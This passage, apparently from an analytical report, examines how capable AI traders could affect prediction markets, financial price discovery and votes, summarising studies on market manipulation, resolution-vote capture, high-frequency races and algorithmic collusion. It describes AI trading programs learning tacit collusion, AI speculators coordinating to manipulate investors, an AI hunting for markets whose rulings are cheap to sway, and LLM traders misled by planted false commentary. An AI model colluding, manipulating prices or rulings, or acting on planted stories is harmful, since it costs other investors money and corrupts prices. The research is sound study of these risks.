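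In real markets, even small manipulations of the price can last. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, placed bets in 817 markets on Manifold, a site whose currency users could donate to charity. For each market, they chose at random whether to raise the price by 5 points, lower it by 5 points, or leave it alone. This opened a 10-point gap between the average prices of the raised and lowered markets. The gap was still 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60 days. A follow-up in markets whose currency users could exchange for dollars gave broadly similar results.

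Rasooly and Rozzi explain this as the result of traders learning from the price. A trader who sees the price rise can't tell whether the buyer knew something, so she raises her own estimate a little and corrects only part of the error. Markets with an outside source of estimates should therefore recover faster. Where Metaculus had the same question, 47% of the gap disappeared within a week, compared with 23% elsewhere, though the difference could be due to chance. Busy markets also recovered faster, with the gap shrinking by 31% where trading volume was above the median and by 19% in the rest.

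Traders also had little to gain from correcting such small errors. Under Hanson's rule with b at 100, returning a price from 0.55 to 0.50 earns 50 cents on average, while returning it from 0.70 earns about $8.70. The reward grows roughly with the square of the error when errors are small, and this also holds on Manifold, which uses a different formula. If a trader paid $8 for an AI forecast, as Astral Codex Ten did, correcting the 20-point error would just cover the cost, but correcting the 5-point error would not. A patient manipulator would therefore do best with many small pushes, each too small to be worth correcting. If AI forecasts became cheaper, the pushes would have to be smaller to go uncorrected.

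Moving a price a long way and holding it there takes far more money. In *Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, Smart, Mark and colleagues (2026) simulated an election market with 100 well-informed bettors and one "whale", a very rich trader who insists on the wrong price. As in the Kelly model, the price settles at an average weighted by money, so if the right price is 0.50 and a whale with 40% of the money insists on 0.60, the price will stay at 0.54. In the simulations, the whale needed about 40% of the money to cause what Smart and colleagues consider a meaningful error. The well-informed bettors earned more when the whale was present. If bettors gave the market price some weight in their own estimates, prices recovered about as fast as when they gave it none. If they followed the market price completely, it recovered more slowly and oscillated.

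The simulated bettors were much better placed to correct errors than the traders on Manifold, because each received a fresh, unbiased and fairly accurate signal of the truth in every round without paying for it. A typical market in Rasooly and Rozzi's sample had 27 traders, many of whom may have known little beyond the price. An AI would make a real market more like the simulated one if it supplied independent forecasts instead of basing them on the price.

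It can be hard even to recognize a manipulator, because a confident forecaster can place exactly the same orders. In the autumn of 2024, one trader used several accounts on Polymarket to build a bet on Donald Trump that press reports put at more than $30 million. Crane and Strumpf (2026), in *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*, report that Polymarket's average price for Trump over the last month of the campaign was 59.5%, 2.4 points above Kalshi's. The economist Rajiv Sethi suggested that someone was probably manipulating the market, then withdrew this two weeks later, when the trader's identity and motive became known.

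### Changing the event, or the ruling on it

Another way to win a bet is to make the event happen. In October 2025, people on Kalshi and Polymarket were betting on which words would be said on an earnings call by Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange. At the end of the call, Coinbase's chief executive, Brian Armstrong, read out the words "Bitcoin, Ethereum, blockchain, staking and Web3". People had bet about $84,000 on these markets. Armstrong treated it as a joke, but someone with a stake in the result could have done the same for money.

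Suppose an event has a 5% chance of happening and a trader can bring it about. Under Hanson's rule with b at 100, the trader can buy Yes shares until the price is close to 1, then cause the event and make almost 100 × ln 20, or about $300. Interference is profitable if it costs less than that. The profit is larger with a larger b, or on an exchange where more people are willing to sell. The extra money in these markets makes the price harder to push, but it also increases the incentive to change the event.

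An accuracy score won't reveal this interference, because the price was close to 1 and the event happened. But the price doesn't show how likely the event was without interference. The danger is greatest when one person can easily decide the outcome, such as whether a speech includes a particular word, and smallest for earthquakes or national elections. A superhuman persuader might be able to influence more events than a human trader can, though how many more is a guess. Exchanges can avoid much of the risk by not listing questions that one person can settle at will.

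Even when nobody interferes with the event, somebody has to rule on what happened. Polymarket leaves many of these rulings to UMA, a blockchain-based system. Anyone can propose an answer by putting down a deposit, and the answer stands if nobody challenges it in time. If someone does and the dispute continues, people who hold UMA's tokens vote on it, and those who have committed more tokens get more votes. Voters who side with the majority earn a reward, and the others lose some of their tokens. Each voter therefore has a reason to vote for whatever they expect most others to vote for, which is usually but not necessarily the truth.

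In March 2025, traders on Polymarket had bet about $7 million on whether Ukraine would agree to Trump's minerals deal before April. Ukraine and the United States did not sign a deal until 30 April, but the token holders who voted on the outcome ruled that the answer was Yes. One holder cast about 5 million tokens from three accounts, roughly a quarter of the votes. Polymarket acknowledged that the ruling contradicted its own clarification of the question but refused to give refunds, saying this was not a market failure.

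Traders who had judged the diplomacy correctly lost their money. The large holder gained no extra votes by splitting the tokens among three accounts, because UMA counts tokens rather than people. But this gives the rich more influence, and a trader who owns enough tokens can vote to turn a losing bet into a winning one. This is profitable whenever the winnings exceed the penalties plus the fall in the tokens' value that a false ruling would cause.

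An information-aggregating mechanism can thus depend on a vote to establish the facts. Its traders have to forecast both the event and the ruling, and where the two may differ, they gain more from a better model of the voters than from a better model of the world. A strategically skilled AI could search thousands of markets for those where the bets are large and the ruling is cheap to influence. Kalshi avoids token votes by ruling on its own markets, so its users have to trust the company instead.

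### Why forecasters need someone to lose

A market can also run short of people willing to trade. The economists Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey proved in 1982 that rational traders who start from the same beliefs will not trade on the basis of private information, a result known as the no-trade theorem. On an exchange, one trader's gain is another's loss. If an AI offers to sell Yes contracts at 60 cents, a rational buyer will take the offer as evidence that they are worth less than that and lower her bid. The AI will accept the lower bid only if its information implies a still lower value, and she can work that out too. Eventually, no price is left at which both expect to gain.

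Trade does happen, because people disagree even when they have the same facts, and because some bet for reasons other than profit, such as fun, loyalty, or insurance against a result they fear. Economists use the term "noise traders" for people who trade for reasons other than information. As Crane and Strumpf explain, standard models predict that noise traders make prices more accurate, since they give informed traders someone to trade with. The noise traders' losses pay for the forecasters' research. The alternative is a sponsor who covers the losses, as under the market scoring rule.

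A superhuman trader makes disagreement harder to sustain. Two people of similar ability can each believe that they are the better judge, but it is much harder to believe that you are a better judge than an opponent with a long record of beating everyone. Traders who want a profit and know that such an AI is on the other side of most orders have good reason to stay away. That leaves people who bet for other reasons and people who don't know the AI is there.

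### Winners and losers on Kalshi and Polymarket

Kalshi gave Crane and Strumpf anonymized records of trading in its election markets from 4 October to 5 November 2024. They sorted the users by how many trades each had made.

| Trades per user | Share of users | Share of volume | Profit per dollar traded, after fees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.0% | 0.1% | −55.9% |
| 2–10 | 57.4% | 1.9% | −9.6% |
| 11–100 | 24.3% | 4.7% | −9.5% |
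| 101–5,000 | 5.1% | 14.6% | −1.6% |
| More than 5,000 | 0.2% | 78.7% | +1.5% |

The heaviest traders were the only group that made money overall, but the table exaggerates the difference in skill. People who traded once put 73% of their money on Kamala Harris, who lost, and they would have done much better if she had won. Some people may also have stopped trading because their first bet went badly, while early winners had more money to keep trading with. Frequent traders also buy and sell the same contracts repeatedly, which raises their volume and pulls their profit per dollar towards zero.

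The heaviest traders were also not especially good at picking the winner. On the two main presidential contracts, they paid prices that implied a 51.8% chance of winning and won 50.8% of the time. Most of their volume came from accounts that held positions on both sides of the same contract. This suggests they earned their money mainly by buying slightly below the going price and selling slightly above it.

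Active traders probably made the price less partisan. Among people with ten trades or fewer, the share of money placed on Republican positions was about 7 percentage points higher in Republican areas than in Democratic areas. Among people with more than 100 trades, who accounted for 93% of the volume, there was no gap. A small minority of active traders can therefore keep a price from reflecting everyone else's loyalties, as the Kelly model would lead us to expect.

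Nobody can tell from these records how many of the heavy traders were AI agents. More than 5,000 trades in 33 days is over 150 a day, so many of them must have used software. But Kalshi's data doesn't label bots, and a conventional trading program would produce the same records as an agent built on a language model. The records also date from 2024, before AI systems came close to the best human forecasters.

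Polymarket's trades are public, but they are recorded by wallet, and one person can own many wallets. Hosseinzadeh, Hosseiny and Jafari (2026), in *Political Orientation and Participation in Prediction Markets*, found that 1% of wallets accounted for 79.2% of trading by value. They warn against inferring skill or private information from a wallet's place in the trading network. A few accounts do most of the trading on both exchanges, but AI's share of that trading is unknown.

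Several reports have found that most Polymarket users lose money. *Beyond Profit Rankings* (Jia and Sun, 2027) examined 1.54 million Polymarket wallets from the start of 2026 to 17 October and found that 68.7% had lost money, while the top 1% had made 89.2% of all profits. CBS News reported in *Most Polymarket users lost money betting on the U.S. midterms, report finds* that more than half the accounts that bet on the November midterms lost money, and that the top 1% took 91% of the profits, or roughly $23 million.

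The Roosevelt Institute's *Since Kalshi's Launch, Ordinary Users Have Lost Half a Billion Dollars* (2026) estimates that ordinary users have lost $500 million on Kalshi since it launched in 2021. The institute, a progressive think tank, argues that professionals take most of the gains and that ordinary users often lose more than they would in traditional gambling.

Some of the winners were merely lucky. Thousands of wallets may bet on the same event, so a single surprising result can make all of them look skilled. In Jia and Sun's tests on simulated data, methods that ignored the connection between bets had false discovery rates of 12.5% to 39.4%, compared with about 0.5% for a method that accounted for it. The concentration of profits is therefore good evidence that most people lose money, but weak evidence that a small group of superior forecasters is beating everyone else.

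Whether the losers are worse off depends on what they would otherwise have done with the money. Someone who moved from a sportsbook to Kalshi was probably losing before. But someone who joined because advertisements promised an easy profit has unintentionally paid for more accurate prices.

### If the losers leave

None of these studies followed the losers to see whether they came back. If casual traders lost 10% of their money every month and nobody deposited more, they would have 28% of it left after a year. An exchange can hide such a decline for a long time if it keeps recruiting new customers, whose losses pay the forecasters.

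Capable traders get paid mostly for forecasting sport. Dan Schwarz, who built Google's current internal prediction market and now runs an AI forecasting company, reports in the magazine Asterisk (2026) that about 90% of Kalshi's trading volume is sports betting. On Polymarket, sport, cryptocurrency prices and elections together make up more than 80%. An AI that trades where it can make the most money will therefore spend most of its effort on questions whose answers are of little use to anyone who isn't betting.

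Markets that attract little money can be badly wrong. In 2021, Kalshi ran weekly markets on COVID-19 cases and vaccinations, which drew an average of $8,000 each. One gave a 3% chance that German cases would pass a certain threshold, a week before the Omicron variant arrived and took them past it. The 24 markets that Kalshi opened on individual House districts in 2024 drew only $236,000 in total. Crane and Strumpf compared these markets with FiveThirtyEight's polling model by Brier score. This is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not), so lower is better. FiveThirtyEight scored 0.192 and Kalshi 0.241, although Kalshi had beaten the same model in the presidential and Senate races.

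More money does not reliably make a market more accurate, however. Asterisk's analysis of thousands of potentially useful markets found a clear link between the two only in markets that lasted at least 90 days. In shorter markets, the extra money may have come from people trading for entertainment, and experts may not have had time to trade. If so, losing casual traders would reduce accuracy little at first, but it would give experts less reason to trade. A sponsor could make up for this with a subsidy, which might be small for a single question now that AI forecasts are cheap.

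### What a cap on stakes does

An exchange could instead limit how much any one trader can stake, which would slow down both whales and professionals. PredictIt, a small research exchange, capped each trader's stake at $850 per contract. Over the last month of the 2024 presidential race, its Brier score (lower is better) was 0.219. Four betting markets without a cap scored between 0.166 and 0.185, and three polling models scored between 0.241 and 0.252.

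Crane and Strumpf argue that the cap kept traders who cared only about profit from outweighing those who bet on their own side. PredictIt's 2016 data fits this argument. Registered Republicans put 58% of their shares on Trump and registered Democrats put 36%, a much wider gap than Crane and Strumpf estimated for Kalshi.

The 2024 scores are weaker evidence than they look because they all depend on one result. Trump's average chance was 53% on PredictIt and 57% to 60% on the uncapped markets, so his victory gave the uncapped markets better scores. If Harris had won with the same prices, PredictIt would have scored better, with about 0.28 to Polymarket's 0.36. PredictIt trailed Kalshi by only 0.011 in the two swing states it also covered and by 0.002 in the two Senate races. It also charged high fees, which can keep prices wrong even without a cap.

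Smart and colleagues draw the opposite lesson from their whale, a bettor with a very large budget, and suggest that regulators consider limiting trade sizes or budgets, particularly for elections. But in their own simulation, well-informed bettors bring the price back, and a cap would also restrict the richest of them. It would also do little to stop anyone who can open many accounts.

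## Price discovery in financial markets: information, speed and collusion

Ordinary financial markets have a steadier supply of losing traders than prediction markets do. People buy shares to save for retirement and sell them to pay for a house, and an airline may buy oil futures to protect itself against rising fuel prices. They accept a small loss on each trade so that they can trade when they want. Their losses pay for price discovery, the process by which trading moves a price towards what the asset is worth on the available information. A superhuman trader could speed this up, but it could also make trading more expensive for everyone else. If only a few traders are that good, they may earn the most by keeping some of what they know out of the price.

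### What informed traders cost everyone else

Lawrence Glosten and Paul Milgrom modelled this cost in *Bid, Ask and Transaction Prices in a Specialist Market with Heterogeneously Informed Traders* (1985). In a simple version, an asset is worth either $0 or $1, with equal odds. A market maker posts two prices, an ask at which it will sell and a lower bid at which it will buy, and traders arrive one at a time. A share α of them know the value, so they buy if it is $1 and sell if it is $0. The others trade for other reasons and are equally likely to buy or sell. The market maker can't tell which traders know the value, and competition from other market makers forces it to break even.

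A purchase is therefore evidence that the asset is worth $1. If it is, the next trader buys with probability α + (1 − α)/2, or (1 + α)/2. If it is worth $0, only uninformed traders buy, and the probability is (1 − α)/2. By Bayes' rule, the market maker's opening prices are

$$\text{ask} = \frac{1+\alpha}{2}, \qquad \text{bid} = \frac{1-\alpha}{2},$$

and the spread between them is exactly α. The market maker loses money to informed traders, a problem called adverse selection, and recovers it from the uninformed through the spread.

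Each purchase multiplies the odds that the asset is worth $1 by (1 + α)/(1 − α), and each sale divides them by the same factor. The factor is 1.22 when α is 0.1 and 3 when α is 0.5, so the market maker learns much more from each trade at the higher α.

| | α = 0.1 | α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Opening bid and ask | $0.45 and $0.55 | $0.25 and $0.75 |
| Average loss of an uninformed first trader | 5 cents | 25 cents |
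| Gain of an informed first trader | 45 cents | 25 cents |
| Average number of trades until the market maker is 95% sure of the true value | 150 | 6 |

More informed trading makes the price accurate 25 times sooner but makes the first trade five times as expensive. The high charge is temporary, and over all the trades it takes for the price to settle, uninformed traders together lose about $6.20 when α is 0.1 and 71 cents when it is 0.5, because informed traders have less time to profit from their secret. An AI that uncovers secrets quickly could therefore save slow investors money overall while causing large losses for those who trade just after it finds one.

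This comparison assumes that uninformed traders keep trading whatever it costs. Someone willing to give up to 10 cents to sell today will sell when α is 0.1 but not when it is 0.5. If such traders stay away, a larger share of the remaining traders is informed, so the market maker has to widen the spread again, and trading can stop altogether.

### Why some error has to remain

In *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980), Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz pointed out that if prices already reflected everything research could reveal, nobody could profit from doing the research that makes prices accurate. Prices must therefore stay just inaccurate enough for traders to earn back what they spend on research.

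The $0-or-$1 asset shows how much error must remain in the price for research to be worthwhile. Suppose a trader can pay to learn the value and then trade one share at the current price. At a price of 50 cents, she gains 50 cents whatever she learns. At 95 cents, she has a 95% chance of gaining 5 cents by buying and a 5% chance of gaining 95 cents by selling, for an average gain of 9.5 cents. If the research costs 10 cents a share, nobody will do it when the share price is 95 cents. If AI cuts the cost to 1 cent, research stays worthwhile until the share price reaches about 99.5 cents.

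Cheaper research should make prices more accurate, provided that investors can still profit from it. A large investor usually splits an order into many small ones to avoid moving the price too soon. A program that recognises the pattern after the first few orders can buy before the rest are placed. The price then adjusts faster, but the investor earns less from her research and may do less of it in future.

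### What earlier trading programs did

Trading programs became common in stock markets in the 2000s. *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?* (2011), by Terrence Hendershott, Charles Jones and Albert Menkveld, measured their effects using a change at the New York Stock Exchange. In 2003 the exchange automated the way it published its best prices, which helped trading programs, and it did so for some stocks months before others. The paper compared stocks that had switched with those that hadn't, to separate the effect of the programs from other changes in the market. In large stocks, the programs narrowed spreads and reduced losses from adverse selection. Quoted prices also adjusted to news with less need for trading.

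In *High-Frequency Trading and Price Discovery* (2014), Jonathan Brogaard, Hendershott and Ryan Riordan studied the fastest trading firms, using data on 120 stocks from 2008 and 2009. When these firms accepted other traders' offers to buy or sell, they tended to trade in the direction of lasting price changes and against temporary pricing errors. This helped make prices more accurate, but the firms' trades predicted price changes only a few seconds ahead.

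In *Does Algorithmic Trading Reduce Information Acquisition?* (2018), Brian Weller measured how much of a stock's reaction to its quarterly earnings happened before the company announced them. If investors had done their research, the price should have moved early. Across 54,879 stock-quarters, prices before the announcement contained 9% to 13% less information for each standard deviation of additional algorithmic trading.

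These findings are compatible because the programs of that period mostly passed on information others had produced. An AI agent that reads filings and interviews suppliers could produce information itself and make up for the human research it discourages. An agent that only detects other people's orders would worsen the problem Weller found.

### The race to be first

A trader can make the same profit by knowing more or by being faster, but the two affect the price very differently. When a trader works out from satellite photographs that a retailer's car parks are empty, and trades on it, the price reflects information that might otherwise have taken weeks to reach the market. Reacting to public news a millionth of a second before everyone else only makes the price adjust a millionth of a second sooner.

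Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim studied this second kind of profit in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015). A futures contract in Chicago and a fund in New York both follow the S&P 500 share index, so when the price of one moves, the other's quotes are briefly out of date. The first trader to reach them makes a nearly riskless profit. One company spent about $300 million on a straighter cable between the two cities, which cut the round-trip time for data from 16 milliseconds to 13. Investment in speed changed which traders made these profits, but the profit per opportunity hardly changed between 2005 and 2011, even as the typical opportunity's duration fell from 97 milliseconds to 7.

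Traders can profit from reacting first to public news because exchanges process messages one at a time, in order of arrival. Suppose ten firms are equally fast and one of them has posted a quote that public news has just made wrong. It tries to cancel the quote while the other nine try to trade on it. That firm wins the race only one time in ten, so it has to widen its spread to cover its losses from the other nine. Ordinary investors therefore pay for adverse selection even though every firm saw the same news.

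Matteo Aquilina, Budish and Peter O'Neill measured the cost of these races in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (2022). They used the London Stock Exchange's message records, which include failed attempts to trade or cancel and so show who lost each race. In the largest stocks, there was about one race per stock per minute. Most often, a race lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second. Races accounted for about 20% of trading volume, and six firms accounted for over 80% of the wins and losses. Each race was worth very little, but together they cost investors about 50 cents on every $10,000 traded. Aquilina and colleagues estimated that ending the races would reduce the cost of trading by 17%, and that races in the world's stock markets were worth about $5 billion a year.

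Budish and colleagues proposed frequent batch auctions as a remedy. The exchange would collect orders for, say, a tenth of a second and then execute trades at the single price where supply meets demand, instead of processing orders one by one. A firm that is a tenth of a millisecond faster than its rivals benefits from its speed only if news arrives in the last tenth of a millisecond before an auction, which is 0.1% of the time. Otherwise, the owner of an outdated quote has time to cancel it. If the owner doesn't, everyone who wants to trade on the quote has to compete on price in the same auction.

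Batch auctions are a uniform rule (one that binds every participant alike), so the exchange doesn't need to know whether a trader is human or AI. Traders who do better research still profit from it. But auctions held every tenth of a second are too frequent to help a person. An agent that digests a 200-page filing in ten seconds will be able to trade on it about a hundred auctions later, before any human analyst can. Hourly auctions would remove that advantage too, but everyone would have to wait up to an hour to trade.

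Language models are far too slow to compete directly in races that last a few millionths of a second. Simple programs on specialised hardware win those races, and an AI would compete by designing better programs.

### How trading programs learn to hold back

A trader who knows more than the market has a reason to trade cautiously, because every share they buy pushes the price closer to the true value and reduces the profit on the rest. The economist Albert Kyle described this problem in 1985. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) uses a version of his model to test whether competing AI traders would learn to jointly limit their trading.

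Each period, traders buy and sell a new asset whose value varies around an average of 1. Two informed traders know its exact value. Noise traders place random orders. A third group, which Dou and colleagues call information-insensitive investors, ignores the news and buys when the price is below 1 and sells when it is above. These could be amateurs who expect prices to return to normal, or pension funds hedging a risk. A market maker sees the total of the informed and random orders but not who placed them, and sets a price that keeps both its holdings and its pricing errors small. At the end of the period, the asset pays out its value.

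For example, suppose the asset is worth $2 and the price starts at $1, rising by one cent for every share the informed traders buy in total. The outcomes below ignore the noise traders.

| | Shares bought by each | Price | Profit of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 33.3 and 33.3 | $1.67 | $11.1 and $11.1 |
| Both hold back as a cartel | 25 and 25 | $1.50 | $12.5 and $12.5 |
| The first cheats on the cartel | 37.5 and 25 | $1.63 | $14.1 and $9.4 |

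Even competing traders stop trading when the price has covered two thirds of the distance to the true value. A cartel stops halfway and earns an eighth more. Dou and colleagues measure how informative prices are by comparing the variance of informed orders with that of random ones. If each informed order is a quarter smaller, this measure falls by 44%. Each member of the cartel can gain by cheating, so the cartel lasts only if something deters them.

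The traders in the experiment were Q-learning programs, which learn by trial and error. Such a program keeps a table with an estimate of how much profit each possible order will bring in each situation, now and later. After every trade, it updates one entry:

$$Q_{\text{new}}(s,x) = (1-\varphi)\,Q_{\text{old}}(s,x) + \varphi\,\bigl[\pi + \rho \max_{x'} Q_{\text{old}}(s',x')\bigr].$$

Here s is the situation, which consists of the asset's current value and the previous period's price and value, x is the order, π is the profit just earned from it, and s′ is the situation that follows. The weight on future profits, ρ, is 0.95. The forgetting rate, φ, is the weight on the latest experience and is normally 0.01. The programs began by placing orders mostly at random and gradually shifted to whichever order had the highest estimate. They could not communicate and had no information that rivals existed.

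Dou and colleagues ran each market 1,000 times and scored profits on a scale where 0 is the competitive level and 1 is the level of a perfect cartel. The programs earned more than the competitive level across a wide range of markets, and they did so in two different ways.

The first route to collusion is a price-trigger strategy, which the programs learned when there was little noise and many information-insensitive investors. Both programs traded cautiously if the previous price had moved only moderately. If it had moved too far, usually because someone had traded aggressively, both traded aggressively in the next period, which reduced their profits. Their average score was about 0.75, and their profits were roughly 10% above the competitive level.

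Programs that know nothing of their rivals can learn to collude because the previous price gives them the information they need. While the programs are choosing orders at random, aggressive orders earn the most, so both programs start out favouring them. Those orders become much less profitable once each program faces an aggressive rival. Each program then finds that an aggressive order after a moderate price leads to a large price change and poor profits afterwards, so it lowers its estimate of that order's value until a cautious order looks better. After a large price change, an aggressive order remains the best choice, so the rival's aggressive orders punish a program that abandons caution.

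Dou and colleagues tested the explanation by forcing one trained program to trade aggressively for a single period. That program gained in that period, but in the next period both programs traded aggressively and earned less than usual. When the researchers removed the previous price from what the programs could see, the score dropped to zero.

The second route is a shared learning bias, which prevails when there is a lot of noise. Suppose a program places a large buy order just as random buying pushes the price up. It loses heavily, rates large orders as very bad and stops using them, so it never gets the results that would correct the rating. If random selling instead makes a large order look very good, the program keeps using it until the average result corrects the rating. Only the underestimates therefore persist, and because large orders are the most exposed to bad luck, both programs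 end up trading cautiously. When Dou and colleagues forced one program to trade aggressively, the other did not react.

Dou and colleagues call the first route to collusion "artificial intelligence" and the second "artificial stupidity". Collusion was strongest when noise was very low or very high and weakest in between. With few information-insensitive investors, only the second route was possible, whatever the noise level. In that case the market maker concentrates on getting the price right, so informed traders have to hide their trades among the noise, and they can no longer tell from the price who has traded aggressively. They proved that even perfectly rational traders could not sustain a price-trigger strategy in such a market.

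The two routes also harm different investors. In the market with little noise, the informed traders earned about 54 each, and the information-insensitive investors lost about 108. With much more noise, the informed traders earned the same profits, but noise traders lost 20 and the information-insensitive investors lost 88. In an even noisier market, the noise traders lost about 125 and the information-insensitive investors made a small profit. By either route, more collusion made prices less informative and errors larger, and made it harder to trade without moving the price.

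### Is it collusion?

The columnist Aaron Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objected to the word "collusion". He wrote that to collude is to have a secret agreement, with a suggestion of wrongdoing, but Dou and colleagues say in their abstract that there was no agreement, communication or intent.

The objection is a good one as a point about blame, especially against the second route, where two programs merely make the same mistake. Dou and colleagues concede that this route may not count as collusion as earlier research on pricing programs defined it. They instead define collusion by behaviour. Traders collude when they earn more than they would under competition and each could gain in the short run by trading harder at the others' expense.

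The objection matters less for prices. Informed traders in ordinary markets also hold back, and the competitive benchmark already allows for this, as the $1.67 price in the example shows. The programs held back more than that, so prices were less informative whether or not we call it collusion. The label does affect the remedy, because competition law relies on evidence of communication or shared intent, and these programs would leave none.

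Real trading programs may not behave this way. The programs in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* needed between 20 million and about 50 billion periods to settle down, which at one trade per second is between eight months and nearly 1,600 years. Yang (2025), in conference slides of the same title, asked whether anyone trains a trading program for that long, and whether market conditions stay the same for long enough. A firm could train its program in a simulation, but the program would then learn how the simulated market and the rivals in it behave.

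### Would more capable traders collude more?

In noisy markets, collusion comes from poor learning, so better learners should collude less. Dou and colleagues treat a lower forgetting rate as a sign of a more intelligent program, because it averages over more experience and is less easily misled by luck. They varied the rate for each trader separately in the noisy market. On the scale from 0 (competition) to 1 (cartel), the profits were:

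| Forgetting rates | First trader | Second trader |
|---|---|---|
| Both 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| First 0.001, second 0.1 | 1.2 | 0.1 |
| Both 0.001 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Each trader earns more with the more intelligent program, whichever program the other uses, but if both upgrade, most of the extra profit disappears. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and competition between firms should push both to upgrade, which also makes prices more informative.

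Dou and colleagues are less optimistic. When they let the programs choose their own forgetting rates, the programs tended to settle on high ones, so they also colluded to remain unsophisticated. This result seems unlikely to carry over to real firms, because the people who choose trading systems can see that a better one would beat their rivals. Firms have already competed for small advantages, paying for a straighter cable to save three milliseconds.

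In quiet markets, where collusion depends on punishment, capability has a different effect. With both forgetting rates at 0.1, the programs scored only about 0.3. They scored 0.7 at 0.01 and 0.4 at 0.001. Dou and colleagues attribute the drop at 0.001 to a random phase that was too short, since a program that learns slowly needs longer to explore. Letting the programs see more of the market's history strengthened collusion and raised profits.

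A superhuman trader would probably avoid the second route, because it would not give up a good strategy after one unlucky trade. But it could work out the first by reasoning, without millions of rounds of practice, wherever it could infer enough from prices about what others have done. It might also find schemes that Q-learning programs cannot. Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) reports on newer research by Dou and Goldstein, in which informed AI speculators could coordinate to manipulate positive-feedback investors, who buy because a price has risen and sell because it has fallen.

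The number of capable traders may matter as much as their intelligence. In the quiet market, collusion weakened as the number of informed traders rose from four to nine. Goldstein, in Wharton's *AI-Powered Collusion in Financial Markets*, lists concentrated AI technology and monopolies on data among the factors that make collusion easier. A cartel will be much harder to hold together if anybody can rent a superhuman trader than if three firms own the only ones.

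### Tests with language models

Agents built on language models are a better guide to future traders than Q-learning programs because they can reason about rivals from the first trade. In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, Tran and Yu (2026) placed such agents in a Kyle market and tested whether they punish a rival for trading more aggressively. They copied a running market, forced one trader in the copy to do so for a single period, and compared the other trader's behavior in the copy and the original.

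None of the language models punished the aggressive trader unless Tran and Yu had told it to, even in the 24 tests where traders could see each other's orders, which makes cheating much easier to detect than seeing only prices. GPT-5.5, the strongest model in the trading tests, traded almost exactly at the competitive level. On a scale where 0 is competition and 1 is a cartel, it scored 0.04 in a market with little random trading and 0.01 in one with a lot.

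Weaker models sometimes looked like a cartel without colluding. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, scored −5.10 in the first market and 1.37 in the second because it hardly adjusted its orders to the amount of random trading. Someone who saw only the second market might have accused it of collusion. Under ordinary noise, Tran and Yu's own Q-learning traders were 86% of the way from competition to a cartel, and their rivals never reacted to cheating, which matches the second route Dou and colleagues described.

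Two of the smaller models did punish when instructed, so the result may depend on the prompt, and an operator who wanted a cartel could instruct the models to form one. Tran and Yu did not test agents with tools or the strongest models from other developers, and more capable models have come out since.

Language models collude more readily when they set product prices. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), two agents that took future profits into account settled on prices about 22% above the competitive level. The gap fell to 11% with four agents and 3% with five. Pairing a language model with a Q-learning program prevented lasting coordination. Collusion should be harder on a large exchange, where a trader faces many anonymous rivals, than in a market where a seller can see exactly what its few rivals charge. Private messages would make collusion easier. *Evolution of Market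 Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) cites an experiment by Agrawal and colleagues in which AI sellers in a simulated auction became more collusive when they could talk to each other.

Even without collusion, a market of AI agents can fail to find the right price. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) tested AI agents in the double auction, the standard laboratory market in which both buyers and sellers call out prices. Human groups usually get close to the competitive price within a few rounds, but the AI agents converged less well.

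Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, obtained better results when the agents received a signal of the asset's value. In their simulated market, the true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. The price tracked these changes more closely as more of the random traders were replaced with language models. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, which had the lowest general ability of the three models, produced the smallest average error (1.33), while Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable, produced the largest (2.10) because it placed smaller orders in response to the same gap between price and value. A model's general intelligence is therefore a poor guide to its effect on price accuracy.

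Ross and colleagues found that more capable models behaved more alike. They gave seven models the same 64 trading scenarios and removed the part of each response explained by the gap between price and value. What remained was more strongly correlated between capable models than between weak ones, and whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference. In prediction markets, copies of one model are the obvious source of shared mistakes, but these results suggest that replacing them with capable models from several developers may not help much.

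Ross and colleagues gave every agent the same false commentary, which claimed that the signal overstated the asset's value by 25% to 30%. When only language models traded, the price was five to seven times further from the true value than in a market of purely random traders. Sonnet traded in the right direction only 42% of the time. The test was harsh because all eight comments in every round agreed and told the agents to trade on the lower estimate. An agent that checked the claim against other sources might have resisted it. But real traders do read the same news, so anyone who can plant a convincing false story could move many AI traders at once.

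Regulators have begun to worry about both problems. Bank of England deputy governor Sarah Breeden said in June that agents reacting in unison could amplify price swings (Constantin 2026, *Bank of England's Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns*). In November her colleague Jonathan Hall also raised concerns about collusion and threats to liquidity (Jakubowski 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*).

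How soon this will matter depends on who lets agents trade. *Agentic traders 'a long way off', say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026) reports that professional traders think agents will not replace them for a while, because an agent could go rogue and because human relationships are valuable. Amateurs may adopt agents sooner. Galanis notes that Robinhood, one of the largest US trading apps, announced in May 2026 that customers could connect their own AI agents to their accounts. If many customers choose the same few models, their orders could move together even though each trades alone.

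## Voting: equal weight, copies and accuracy

In an ordinary vote, every copy of an agent that has a ballot counts as much as a person, whereas splitting money among copies gives an agent no extra influence over a market price. Suppose a proposal passes by 550 votes to 450. If one opponent had voted under 101 additional names, the proposal would have failed by 551 to 550. The opponent would need only software that can open accounts, not skill at forecasting or strategy.

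If the 101 names all belong to one person, this is fraud. The organisers can prevent it by checking that each voter is a different human being, for example with personhood credentials, which prove this digitally without revealing who the person is. But if the names belong to 101 digital minds, each with as good a claim to a vote as any human, the problem isn't fraud and checking for duplicates won't solve it.

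### Digital minds with a claim to vote

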